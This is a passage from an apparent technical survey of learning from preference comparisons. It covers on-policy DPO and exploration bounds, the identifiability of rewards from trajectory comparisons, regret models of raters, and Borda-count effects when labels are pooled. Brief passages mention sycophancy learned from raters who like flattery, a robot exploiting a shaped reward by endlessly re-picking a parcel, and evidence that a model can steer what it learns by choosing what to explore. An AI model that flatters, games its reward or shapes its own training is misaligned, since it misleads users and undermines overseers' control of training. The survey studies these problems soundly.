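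New data don't help if the update rule leads to the wrong policy. REBEL, a method that fits the policy to a reward model's scores, measures the KL penalty from the previous round's policy instead of from π_ref. Kim and colleagues point out that the reward then accumulates, so after K exact rounds the policy is proportional to π_ref e^(Kr/β). In the example with the honest, flattering and bad responses at β = 1, five rounds would raise the honest share to 99.6 per cent instead of the intended 80. This overshoot is harmful when there are several good responses, because the same process would eliminate all but the top-scoring one. In the chat experiment, REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8 per cent in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth. A version that subtracts the reward already accumulated reached 44.1 per cent in the fifth round. These differences are small but in the predicted direction.

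### Responses the starting model almost never produces

On-policy sampling improves coverage only if the first batches contain some of the responses that matter. Suppose the learner in the example labels 500 pairs per round instead of 10,000 and keeps all its comparisons. The first batch will contain about one pair of G with F, and there is a 15 per cent chance that G appears and loses every time. If that happens and the model class allows reward differences of at most 1, G's estimated reward drops to 1 below F's, and the next policy produces G less than once in 20 million samples. The learner would need about 11 million more pairs to see G again. Until then, its policy fits all the comparisons but does not improve.

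Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this problem is unavoidable for online DPO, which labels one pair from the current policy at a time and refits to all the pairs so far. For any β below about 0.087, they construct a problem with two responses in which, with a probability that does not shrink as β falls, every policy in the first

½ e^(1/(8β))

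rounds falls short of π* by at least 1/8. At β = 0.01 that is 134,000 rounds, but at β = 0.05 it is only 6, so the theorem matters mainly when the penalty is very weak. The result also holds for offline DPO and for versions that label large batches.

*Passive exploration* is their term for sampling from the current policy without deliberately searching for new responses. The number of labels it requires is at least of order min(C*, e^(R_max/β)), where C* is the largest ratio π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) and R_max is the range of rewards. If the starting model writes a correct proof once in a million attempts, the learner has to collect on the order of a million labels before it has anything to reinforce.

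### What deliberate exploration buys

A learner that explores deliberately does not need a starting model with good coverage. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, introduce *coverability*, which is the smallest concentrability coefficient that any data distribution could achieve for all candidate policies at once:

C_cov = min over μ of the largest d^π(s,a)/μ(s,a), over all π, s and a.

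For a single choice of response, C_cov is the sum of each response's highest probability under any candidate policy. This follows because C·μ(y) must be at least the highest probability of y, and μ sums to 1. With two responses, C_cov is at most 2, however rarely π_ref produces one of them. If every possible response has a candidate policy that always produces it, C_cov equals the number of responses.

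The 2022 paper proves that low coverability is enough for efficient learning, even if the learner does not know the best distribution μ. The algorithm keeps every value function consistent with its data and follows the one that predicts the highest reward. Under Bellman completeness, its average loss over T episodes falls like √(C_cov/T), up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the number of steps. A distribution that covers only the best policy is enough for offline learning, but its existence does not help here, because every problem has such a distribution (the best policy's own data qualifies).

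*Exploratory preference optimisation* (XPO) applies this principle to DPO. In each round, the learner samples one response from its current policy and another, ỹ, from π_ref, then has a rater compare them. The next policy minimises the usual DPO loss plus

α Σ log π(ỹ_i|x_i),

where the sum runs over all the reference responses so far and α > 0. The extra term rewards a policy for making these familiar responses less likely. The probability has to go elsewhere, and the DPO loss keeps it away from responses that raters have rejected. If no rater has seen G, the DPO loss does not restrict its probability, so the extra term pushes it up until G appears in a comparison.

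The extra term would do the same for the bad response U. With a fixed data set, pessimism is meant to prevent this error. When raters label the next batch, however, they reject U and the learner drops it. The right way to treat uncertainty therefore depends on whether new labels are available. Exploration still leads the policy to produce bad responses until raters reject them.

Xie and colleagues (2024) prove that XPO's loss falls like √(C_cov/T) after T comparisons, with no factor of e^(1/β). The bound does contain a factor of e^(2R_max) from the Bradley–Terry model, which is about 7 for rewards between 0 and 1 but nearly 9 million for a range of 8. They also find that if both responses come from the current policy, instead of one coming from π_ref, the learner can stop exploring even when π_ref has good coverage. In the example where G lost its first comparison, sampling one response from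 π_ref would produce G about once in every 1,000 pairs instead of once in 11 million.

### Fewer labels but just as many samples

XPO reduces the number of labels, but its training objective is not convex, and no one has shown that a learner can minimise it efficiently. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that some computational cost is unavoidable. They count labels and samples separately and assume that the learner discovers a response's features only by sampling it. For linear softmax policies with rewards in a range of 1, any method must either label at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw at least on the order of

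min(e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C*)

samples. At β = 0.05 and with 8,000 features, the first two terms are both about 22,000.

In the construction, a single hidden response has a high reward. The learner can find this response by sampling about C* times from π_ref. It can also sample from other policies in the class, but these rarely produce the response unless θ already points almost exactly at θ*, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with d. Deliberate exploration therefore can't remove the dependence on the starting model, and can only reduce the number of labels needed by drawing more samples.

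Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, makes this shift. It first draws many pairs from π_ref and requests labels only for pairs whose feature difference is large in directions that earlier labels don't cover. The number of labeled pairs stays below a limit that depends on the number of features and the required accuracy, however many pairs it draws. It then repeatedly fits a reward r̂ to the labels, sets r̂ to zero wherever the labels give too little information, and samples responses in proportion to π_ref e^(r̂/β). It generates these samples by drawing responses from π_ref and rejecting most of them. The number of labels needed grows with d² and does not depend on C*, while the number of samples is proportional to C*. Even after training, each response from the final policy takes about C* draws from π_ref.

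In the proof example, the learner still generates about a million attempts, but a checker needs to score only those that differ from earlier ones in informative ways. This saves a lot of time or effort when checking is slow or done by people. Foster and colleagues also show that methods like XPO, which explore only with policies from the trained class, cannot combine so few labels with polynomial running time.

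The learner needs even fewer samples if it can explore one token at a time and the intended policy has a suitable step-by-step form. Foster and colleagues prove that the number of samples can then depend on coverage at the level of tokens, where the ratio may be 2 instead of a million, as in the earlier example with 20 coin tosses.

### Mixing old, new and designed comparisons

Most companies already have comparisons from earlier models. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, add them to XPO. In each round, the learner labels one new pair, draws a fixed number of old pairs at random, and fits the policy to all its new pairs and the old ones it has drawn. If the old pairs already determine the reward in most directions, exploration can focus on the remaining directions.

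For linear rewards with d features, Bose and colleagues prove that the loss after T new comparisons is at most of order √(d·d_hyb/T), where d_hyb is the number of directions that the old data cover poorly. For purely offline or purely online learning, they prove worst-case lower bounds of order √(d²/n) after n comparisons. With 100 features and 10 poorly covered directions, the hybrid scheme would need about a tenth as many new comparisons. This estimate somewhat favors the scheme, because T leaves out the old comparisons and the upper bound has an additional factor of R_max e^(2R_max). Old comparisons between mediocre responses are useful if they reveal how raters value the features, even if the old data contain nothing that the best policy would produce. The scheme was tested only in a simulation with 500 responses and 100 features, where it had a lower loss than purely offline and purely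 online methods for the same total number of comparisons.

Kim and colleagues propose choosing the additional pairs before training. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed *G-optimal design*, a distribution that minimizes the largest uncertainty about any response. Because comparisons measure only differences between responses to the same prompt, Kim and colleagues first find the best distribution of responses for each prompt, then choose how often to use each prompt so that the comparisons together cover all directions. In the example with G and F, the design produces each half the time, so a first batch of 10,000 pairs would contain thousands of informative ones instead of 20.

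With this design, two rounds of about dR²/ε² comparisons are enough, and the bound no longer depends on the starting model's coverage. The theorem doesn't contradict Foster and colleagues' lower bound, because Kim and colleagues' learner knows the features of every response in advance and can request any of them. That assumption is realistic for a short list of candidate answers. A language model has far too many possible responses to list, so a company would have to build the design from responses it can actually generate, and the bound would again depend on the starting model.

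### When fresh comparisons correct the policy

New comparisons can remove some errors that no amount of the old data could. For example, the earlier learner could end up rewarding length alone because its data never separated length from accuracy. Rewarding length makes its policy more likely to produce long responses, both accurate and inaccurate. As long as the starting model sometimes produces both kinds, the new pairs will include comparisons between them, which the old data lacked. Raters choose the accurate response, and the estimate shifts from length to accuracy.

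The error remains if it leads the policy away from those comparisons, as when G loses its only comparison and the policy stops producing it. Evidence from 2026 suggests that a model can also influence what it learns in training by choosing what to explore. An exploration bonus or a fixed share of responses from π_ref can bring G back, but neither will quickly find a response that π_ref produces once in a billion samples and whose features the learner has never observed.

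Fresh comparisons also can't correct a bias in the labels. Kim and colleagues note that if the labels don't follow the true preferences, the learned preferences converge to those of the labeller. With the raters who enjoy flattery, on-policy DPO still converges to the policy that flatters 64 per cent of the time. Its better coverage only reduces the number of comparisons it needs to get there.

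## What trajectory comparisons reveal about the reward

More comparisons can fail to correct a policy even when the labels are unbiased. If a single unbiased rater compared every possible pair of trajectories so many times that the probability of every choice were known exactly, several rewards could still fit these probabilities perfectly. Whether this matters depends on how the learner uses the reward.

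### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe a data source as a function f that takes a reward and returns everything unlimited data of that kind would reveal, such as the probability of each choice. A downstream task is a function g that takes a reward and returns what the designer wants from it, such as the best policy. An *invariance* of f or g is a change in the reward that leaves that function's output the same.

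A learner that fits the data perfectly can end up with any reward r for which f(r) = f(r*). The source is therefore sufficient for the task when, for all rewards r₁ and r₂,

f(r₁) = f(r₂) implies g(r₁) = g(r₂).

Feedback is sufficient for a task only if every change to the reward that leaves the feedback unchanged also leaves the task's result unchanged. Comparisons leave a constant in the reward undetermined for each prompt. This does not matter if the task is only to find the intended policy, but it does if the company also wants to withhold any answer whose reward is below zero, because the comparisons do not determine which answers those are.

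For trajectories with several steps, the most important invariance is *potential shaping*. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, with Φ = 0 at states that end the task, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state. Skalse and colleagues work out which changes to the reward each kind of comparison cannot detect. A *fragment* is any finite piece of a trajectory, and a noiseless rater always picks the option with the higher total reward.

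| What the rater compares | Labels | Changes in the reward that stay undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments of any length | Bradley–Terry | Any change to impossible transitions |
| Full trajectories | Bradley–Terry | Shaping with the same Φ at every starting state; any change to unreachable transitions |
| Fragments of any length | Noiseless | At least multiplication by a positive constant and any change to impossible transitions; in some environments, every change that preserves the order of the transition rewards and keeps zero at zero |
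| Full trajectories | Noiseless | At least the changes in the second row and multiplication by a positive constant |
| Lotteries over full trajectories | Noiseless | Exactly the changes in the second row and multiplication by a positive constant |

A transition is impossible if the environment never produces it, and unreachable if no trajectory from a starting state contains it. The complete list of invariances for noiseless comparisons of full trajectories is still unknown.

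### Why mistakes reveal the size of a difference

The first row of the table has a short proof. The rater compares a single step with an empty fragment, whose total reward is 0. If p is the probability that the rater prefers the step, the step's reward is log(p/(1 − p)).

A noiseless rater's choices would reveal only whether the step's reward is positive. Like the recorded majority votes, they would show that the honest response H beats the flattering response S, but not by how much. Suppose S has a reward of 0, U has −2, and H has either 1 or 5. The noiseless rater makes the same choices in both cases, but at β = 1 the intended policy produces H 80 per cent of the time if H's reward is 1 and 99.6 per cent of the time if it is 5. The cases can be distinguished by how often a Bradley–Terry rater chooses S over H, which is in 27 per cent of comparisons if H's reward is 1 and about one in 149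 if it is 5.

Noiseless comparisons can reveal more when the rater can combine options. If a rater is exactly indifferent between doing one task once and another task twice, the first is worth twice as much, ignoring discounting. Lotteries also reveal the relative sizes of reward differences. If H, S and U have rewards of 1, 0 and −2, the rater is indifferent between S and a gamble that gives H with probability 2/3 and U otherwise. If H is worth 5 instead, that probability falls to 2/7. But multiplying all three rewards by 5, to get 5, 0 and −10, doesn't change any of the indifference points. Noiseless lottery comparisons are therefore enough to find the policy with the highest average reward, but not the intended policy at a given β, which depends on the absolute size of the differences.

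Skalse and colleagues stress that noisy labels are this informative only if the noise has the right form. We can learn only the order from a rater who makes a mistake in 10 per cent of comparisons, however large the difference in reward. Their theorem also assumes that the noise level is known. If one rater chooses H with probability σ(r(H) − r(S)) and a less consistent rater chooses it with probability σ(0.2 × (r(H) − r(S))), then a difference of 1 for the first rater produces the same label probabilities as a difference of 5 for the second. The usual method avoids this problem by measuring rewards in units of the rater's noise, but then β has to be in these units too. Two groups of raters with the same values but different levels of care would therefore lead to different policies at the same β.

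### Different rewards with the same best policy

A warehouse robot picks up parcel A or parcel B at a dock. The task ends when it delivers the parcel, and rewards are not discounted. The two rewards below give the same total for each complete trajectory, 3 for A and 1 for B, so comparisons of full trajectories cannot distinguish them. The second comes from the first by shaping, with Φ = 3 when the robot holds A, 1 when it holds B, and 0 otherwise.

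| Step | Reward paid on delivery | Reward paid on pickup |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up A | 0 | 3 |
| Deliver A | 3 | 0 |
| Pick up B | 0 | 1 |
| Deliver B | 1 | 0 |

Parcel A is the best choice under both rewards. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the differences between those values don't change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the best policies in every Markov decision process. Skalse and colleagues show that it also preserves policies that maximise reward plus an entropy bonus. A KL penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus a fixed addition to the reward, so shaping preserves the intended policy too.

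In a fixed environment, Bradley–Terry comparisons of either fragments or full trajectories determine the best policy in every state the robot can reach. Noiseless comparisons of fragments do not always determine it, because the reward can change in a way that keeps the transition rewards in the same order but makes a different action best.

### When the environment changes

Suppose the warehouse later installs a return chute, which lets the robot put a parcel back and start again. This transition was impossible in training, so no comparison contains it, and the learner may give it a reward of 0 under either version.

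With the delivery reward, putting A back gains nothing, so the robot should deliver it. With the pickup reward, the robot should repeatedly put A back and pick it up again, because every pickup earns 3. Over 20 steps this earns 30, compared with 3 for delivering the parcel, so the robot never delivers anything. Correct shaping would subtract 3 for putting A back, but nothing in the training data enforces this penalty. More comparisons can correct the policy only if they include the new transition, which those from the old warehouse do not.

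Comparing fragments would rule out the pickup reward. Raters who care about deliveries would be indifferent between picking up A and doing nothing, but the pickup reward predicts that they would choose the pickup 95 per cent of the time. The reward for putting a parcel back would still be arbitrary. If the network happened to give it a reward of 1, the best plan over 20 steps would be to put a parcel back nine times and then deliver A, for a total of 12.

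Trajectory comparisons transfer well when the new environment changes only the probabilities of transitions that were already reachable, because shaping still doesn't change which policy is optimal. Demonstrations transfer less well. Suppose an action succeeds half the time, and a demonstrator's behaviour shows that it is worth 1 on average. Success could be worth 2 and failure 0, or the reverse. If the success rate rises to 90 per cent, the action is worth 1.8 under the first reward and 0.2 under the second, so it is better than a safe action worth 1 only under the first.

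Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result for rewards that can depend on the outcome of an action as well as on the action itself. If a data source depends on the reward only through the average value of each action, the learned reward can take any average value wherever the transition probabilities have changed. Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse demonstrations at greater length in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes such ambiguity as the main obstacle to reusing learned rewards and proposes a robust approach to it. Skalse and colleagues suggest gathering data from several environments, which can remove ambiguity that no amount of data from one environment would remove.

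### Judging outcomes or decisions

All these results assume the *partial-return* model, in which the rater adds up the rewards in each fragment. Knox and colleagues doubt that people do this. For example, a robot starts five steps from a goal and receives a reward of −1 per step. In one fragment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both fragments have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts that raters choose each equally often.

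Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a segment, meaning a fragment of fixed length, by its *regret*. Regret is how much expected reward the segment's actions lose compared with the best possible actions:

regret = Σ_t [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t,a_t)].

Here Q*(s,a) is the value of taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, and V*(s) is the value of acting optimally from the start. The segment that moves towards the goal has zero regret. The other segment has a regret of 4, because it uses two steps and leaves the robot two steps further away. If the difference in regret replaces the difference in reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, raters choose the first segment 98 per cent of the time.

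Suppose we have unlimited comparisons of all pairs of segments of a given length. Knox and colleagues call a preference model *identifiable* if any reward and discount factor that best fit these comparisons have the same optimal policies as the true ones, for every segment length and every environment. This is Skalse and colleagues' sufficiency criterion for one task, except that the discount factor is also unknown.

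The regret model is identifiable even with a noiseless rater. A segment has zero regret, the minimum, exactly when all its actions are optimal, so the segments that no other segment beats show which actions are optimal in each state. Knowing the optimal actions is enough for plain reward maximisation but not for a KL-penalised policy. For single responses, regret differences are reward differences, so a noiseless rater reveals only the order of H, S and U, which doesn't determine how often the policy should produce each.

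The partial-return model fails the test in several ways:

- **A risky action.** A safe action pays 0, and a risky one pays either r_win or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is better if r_win is 11 and worse if it is 9. A noiseless rater ranks winning above the safe result and the safe result above losing in both cases.
- **Short segments.** Ending a task immediately costs 3, while a detour takes two steps. The detour is better if each of its steps costs 1 and worse if each costs 2. A noiseless rater who compares single steps prefers a detour step to ending immediately in both cases.
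- **Tasks of variable length.** Adding a constant to the reward of every step changes nothing when the segments have equal length, even if the labels are noisy. But changing −1 per step to +1 turns a robot that hurries to the goal into one that avoids it.
- **An unknown discount factor.** Suppose one action pays 1 now and another pays 1.5 at the next step. The second is better only if γ is above 2/3, and comparisons of single steps contain no information about γ.

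These counterexamples are consistent with Skalse and colleagues' result that Bradley–Terry comparisons of fragments determine the reward of every possible transition. Skalse and colleagues assume a known discount factor and allow comparisons between fragments of different lengths, which reveal a constant added to every step.

Bradley–Terry noise resolves the first example in theory, but it needs a lot of data. A rater would choose the safe result over a win about once in 60,000 comparisons if r_win is 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is 9. A company with 1,000 comparisons would probably see no such choice in either case.

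### What people do

Knox and colleagues tested both models on a delivery game played on a 10 × 10 grid. They taught participants the rewards as amounts of money and let them play before asking them to compare segments. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The average loss on held-out preferences was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57, 54 and 50 per cent for the participant's actual choice, so the regret model is better, but neither model predicts individual choices well.

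The choice of model mattered most when data were scarce. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the partial-return model. With 181 or more, both models always led to one, although the regret model was usually slightly better. The partial-return model also benefited from a second round of data, which the researchers collected to improve its performance. Without that round, its policy was worse than choosing actions at random.

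The game had no random transitions, so the experiment could not show whether people judge decisions or outcomes when luck is involved. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates regret from a third model, *change in expected return*, which adds a segment's reward to the change in value between its first and last states. The two models are equivalent without randomness. In the risky example with r_win at 11, the risky action has zero regret even when it loses, but its change in expected return is then −10.5.

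The researchers also tried to make people follow a chosen model. Participants followed regret or partial return closely when they saw the relevant quantity for each segment, or when they were trained to use it. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some settings. In a follow-up experiment with a new task, participants trained on one of the models no longer followed it, perhaps because of fatigue. Instructing raters can therefore make a learner's assumption more accurate, but the effect may not carry over to another task.

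### Reading one kind of judgement as another

If people judge by regret and the learner assumes partial return, the learner takes the optimal advantage, Q* − V*, to be the reward, a mistake that *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines. In the training environment this can be harmless, because

Q*(s,a) − V*(s) = E[r(s,a,s′) + γV*(s′)] − V*(s),

which is the true reward after shaping with Φ = V*, averaged over the outcomes of the action. The best policy is therefore the same, unless an undetected constant changes it in a task of variable length.

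The average, however, includes the old environment's transition probabilities. For the warehouse robot, picking up A has an advantage of 0 and picking up B has an advantage of −2. If parcel A later disappears and trying to pick it up ends the task with nothing, the robot should choose B, but a learned reward that depends only on states and actions still favors A. Using the regret model correctly does not solve this problem, because regret depends on the reward only through average action values. Regret comparisons thus identify the best policy in the training environment more reliably, but outcome comparisons retain information that may be needed if the environment changes.

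Regret also assumes that the rater knows what optimal behaviour is. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a rater who wants a robot to reach a treasure on its right but wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, and so prefers a step to the left. If a learner knows the true layout and assumes that this preference reflects regret, it infers a large reward on the left. The paper instead scores a fragment by its *bootstrapped return*, which is its total reward plus the rater's own estimate of the future value of its last state. The wrong belief then becomes part of the value estimate, which the learner can discard, and the inferred reward still favours reaching the treasure.

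They prove that any reward recovered in this way expresses the rater's preferences over complete futures if those preferences follow some reward and the rater judges fragments by imagining a consistent continuation. The rater must also believe that the effects of any fragment eventually fade, which rules out believing that some mistakes are irreversible. The method still works if people judge by partial return, since the learner can fit a value estimate of zero. *SP3O* (2026) takes a similar middle course for training policies without a reward model. It includes a value function in the preference model without making all the assumptions of regret.

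Another option is to compare only complete trajectories. Knox and colleagues show that regret and partial return make the same predictions if the environment is deterministic and both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses full trajectories partly for this reason, but notes that this makes it harder to tell which steps earned the reward.

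### One rater with several goals

A rater who cares about both speed and safety may be unable to choose between a fast, risky journey and a slow, safe one. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets raters answer "incomparable" in such cases. In its model, the probability of each answer depends on the differences between the two journeys, summed across goals, and on how much these differences vary.

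With sufficiently varied comparisons and a reward that is linear in known features, unlimited labels determine the sum of the goals but not the separate goals. With two goals, the learner can't tell which is which. With three, an option that is better by 3 on one goal and equal on the others produces the same labels as one that is worse by 1 on that goal and better by 2 on each of the other two. In both cases, the differences sum to 3 and have the same spread, and a single transformation can make this substitution across all comparisons.

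This ambiguity is harmless if the designer wants the policy with the highest sum, but it becomes a problem if the designer later decides to double the weight on safety, because the labels do not determine which part of the learned reward is safety.

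## Rankings pooled over many prompts or many people

A single rater with several goals weighs them before answering. When a company pools labels from many prompts or many people, the training method has to weigh the preferences, which requires information about how much each one matters. Rankings do not contain this information, so the learner can settle on the wrong policy even when the labels are all correct and cover every pair of responses. The problem arises when one policy or one reward has to serve prompts or people that it cannot tell apart.

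### One capability for three queries

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) describes post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, as learning to route queries. The pretrained model has a set S₀ of capabilities, such as answering directly or checking each step, and any capability can answer any query. The model maps each query to an internal representation, which determines which capability is used. Zhao and colleagues assume that post-training changes this routing but adds no capabilities, based on evidence that it mostly reinforces what a model can already do. There are far more possible queries than representations, so some queries that need different capabilities will be routed to the same one.

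In the extreme case, the model sends every query to the same capability, and post-training only determines which one. The table adds numbers to their example of this case.

| Capability | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total value | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

*Borda count* is a voting rule that gives a capability one point for every alternative it beats on each query. It selects A, although C is worth the most in total. C never comes first but is always close to the best, and the rankings do not show how close. If C were worth only 0.1 on each query, the rankings would be the same, but C's total would be 0.3 and A would be the right choice.

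If the model could tell the queries apart, it would use A for the first two and B for the third, for a total of 3. The rankings would be enough to find this policy. They are not enough only when the model has to trade one query off against another.

### How large the loss can get

Zhao and colleagues prove that this can happen with any pretrained model and any training algorithm. For each pair, there is an objective on which the best model reachable by post-training is better than the learned one by a factor of order √|S₀|, where |S₀| is the number of capabilities. This holds even when the algorithm can request unlimited comparisons on any query during training and every answer is correct.

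To see how the proof works, suppose a model has 100 capabilities and again sends all queries to the same place. Divide the queries into ten equal groups, so that group 1 ranks capability 1 first, group 2 ranks capability 2 first, and so on, with the remaining capabilities in a fixed order. The algorithm uses these rankings to choose a policy, which may pick capabilities at random. The policy must give at least one of the first ten capabilities, say number 7, a probability of at most a tenth. The rankings are consistent with a world in which capability 7 is worth nearly 1 on queries in group 7 and every other capability is worth nearly nothing on them, while on queries in the other groups every capability is worth about 0.01. In that world, always using capability 7 gives about 0.11 per query, but the learned policy gets at most about 0.02.

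For models that do route queries, the proof assigns queries to groups at random and shows that, for some assignment, no available routing separates the groups well. Under such an assignment, two versions of the same maths problem may need different capabilities. Real queries probably have more structure, and the full version of the bound gets weaker as the model's routing gets finer. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that holds for every objective, but it doesn't establish how large the loss is on a typical one.

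Zhao and colleagues argue that reasoning is a practical case in which C is *backtracking*, where a model stops to recheck or revise its work. Suppose a direct answer is right on 70 per cent of problems, and backtracking solves those and another 20 per cent. If raters prefer the shorter answer whenever both are correct, the direct strategy wins on 70 per cent of problems and loses on 20 per cent, so it ranks higher despite being less accurate.

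A test of the premise used 50 questions, each with two correct answers, only one of which backtracked. Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as the rater, preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of the pairs, whether it had standard or minimal instructions. Since both answers were always correct, the test measures how backtracking affects the rater's preference, but not how often it corrects a wrong answer. The rater was also a model, so people might choose differently.

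### When mistakes reveal strengths

Bradley–Terry noise in the raters' choices can remove the problem if each label stays attached to its query. With utilities on the scale of the table, raters would choose A over C 52 per cent of the time on each of the first two queries, and C over A 71 per cent of the time on the third. From these rates, the learner can recover A's utility minus C's for each query (0.1, 0.1 and −0.9), add the differences up and conclude that C is better by 0.7 in total.

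This depends on the exact form of the noise. Zhao and colleagues also consider raters who choose a over b with probability u(a)/(u(a) + u(b)), where u is utility. This is also a Bradley–Terry model, but its scores are linear in utility instead of exponential. The choice probabilities determine only the ratio of the utilities, so a three-to-one preference fits utilities of 0.9 and 0.3 as well as 0.09 and 0.03. The learner therefore can't tell which queries have more at stake. They prove that the loss can reach a factor of order |S₀|. This is larger than the loss for noiseless rankings because this theorem allows the total utility of the capabilities to differ between queries, while the other does not.

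Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, doubt that the noise in raters' choices reflects the importance of an improvement at all. Raters will almost always prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The choice rates are nearly equal, so a Bradley–Terry fit treats the two improvements as equally important. Preference datasets also typically contain only one comparison of each pair, so estimating a pair's choice rate requires relying on similar pairs.

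### Why one reward produces Borda count

The standard method makes matters worse by fitting a single reward to everyone's labels. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study *hidden context*, which is anything that influences the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the instructions they followed or their mood. They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit to such data ranks responses by Borda count.

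The result follows from a condition that the best fit satisfies. If all pairs are equally common, the fitted rewards r̂ satisfy, for each response a,

Σ_b σ(r̂(a) − r̂(b)) = Σ_b P(a beats b),

where P is the win rate in the pooled labels. The left side increases with r̂(a), so the response with the highest average win rate gets the highest reward. Fitting one reward to the rankings in the three-query example gives A a reward of 0.47, C a reward of 0 and B a reward of −0.47. More labels would make the win rates more precise but would leave A on top.

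Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the effect with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Suppose 80 per cent of its users have high incomes and are slightly annoyed by information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the information has a utility of −1 for each of them. For the other 20 per cent it has a utility of 10. The average utility is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but users choose other content in four out of five comparisons, so the information's fitted reward relative to that content is log(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39.

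Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a response's Borda count is its average percentile in each person's own ranking. A student who needs the grant to afford college and a student who slightly prefers some other topic therefore have equal influence. They acknowledge that this can be good, because a policy that follows the most intense preferences could be dangerous.

Borda count agrees with average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each response. The fitted reward can still get the order wrong even when the majority prefers the response with the higher average utility in every pair. No deterministic method can recover the order of the average utilities in every case, even from unlimited comparisons.

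Percentiles also depend on what else raters compare, so the winner can depend on which responses the company happened to include. Suppose we add two poor capabilities to the earlier example. On the first two queries they rank below everything else, and on the third they rank between C and A. The Borda points are now 9 for C and 8 for A, so the fit selects C, although nobody has changed their mind about A or C.

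### How much average utility people can lose

If individual raters make mistakes according to the Bradley–Terry model, their pooled labels contain some information about the strengths of their preferences. In this model, a person with utilities u between 0 and 1 chooses a over b with probability σ(λ(u(a) − u(b))), where a larger λ means more consistent choices. Suppose the three queries are instead three equally large groups of people whose labels are anonymous. As long as λ is below about 14, the people who slightly prefer A to C choose C often enough for C to have the highest average win rate. Above that, A has the highest, so more consistent raters can lead to a worse policy.

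Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss by *distortion*, a term from voting theory. Distortion is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the learned policy, in the worst case. They prove that if each person provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(λ/2) × (1 + e^(−λ))/(1 − e^(−λ)),

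even with unlimited people. This is about 1.08 at λ = 1 and 5 at λ = 10.

In the construction behind this bound, a small minority strongly prefers one special response. At λ = 10, suppose 4.8 per cent of people value this response at 1 and every other response at 0. The other 95.2 per cent value it at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The minority chooses the special response almost every time, and the majority rejects it only slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so the labels split evenly for every pair of responses. The special response has an average utility of 0.048, five times that of any other, but the data don't reveal this difference. With several comparisons per person, a learner might notice that some people almost always choose the same response. Gölz and colleagues show that the bound still holds for common voting rules, including Borda count.

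One known method achieves this bound. *Nash learning from human feedback* looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats in more than half of comparisons. Let L = 1/4 be the slope of σ at zero and ℓ = (σ(λ) − 1/2)/λ its average slope between 0 and λ. For utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(λ(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ λ(Lu − ℓv).

The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons against the policy with the highest average utility, so averaging the inequality over people and responses gives 0 ≤ L × (the Nash policy's utility) − ℓ × (the best policy's utility). The distortion is therefore at most L/ℓ, which equals the lower bound. For the reward-based method without a KL limit, Gölz and colleagues prove only that the distortion lies between roughly λ and λ²/4 when λ is large.

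### A reward fitted to the wrong comparisons

With a KL limit, the distortion of the reward-based method can grow exponentially in λ. Take λ = 10 and three responses a, b and c. Nearly everyone values them at 0.1, 0 and 1, but one person in 5,000 values them at 0, 1 and 0. The average utility is about 0.1 for a and 0.0002 for b. Almost all comparisons in the data involve c, which nearly always wins. But b beats c about 2.5 times in 10,000 and a beats c about 2.2 times, because b's few supporters almost always choose it over c. In direct comparisons a beats b 73 per cent of the time, but these are so rare that they barely affect the fit, which gives b the higher reward.

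This mistake matters only when the policy cannot produce c, the best response. Suppose the reference policy splits its output between a and b and almost never produces c. A tight KL limit then forces the policy to choose between a and b. It chooses b, which gives people about a five-hundredth of the average utility that a would. At λ = 20, the same construction can reduce average utility by a factor of about 7 million.

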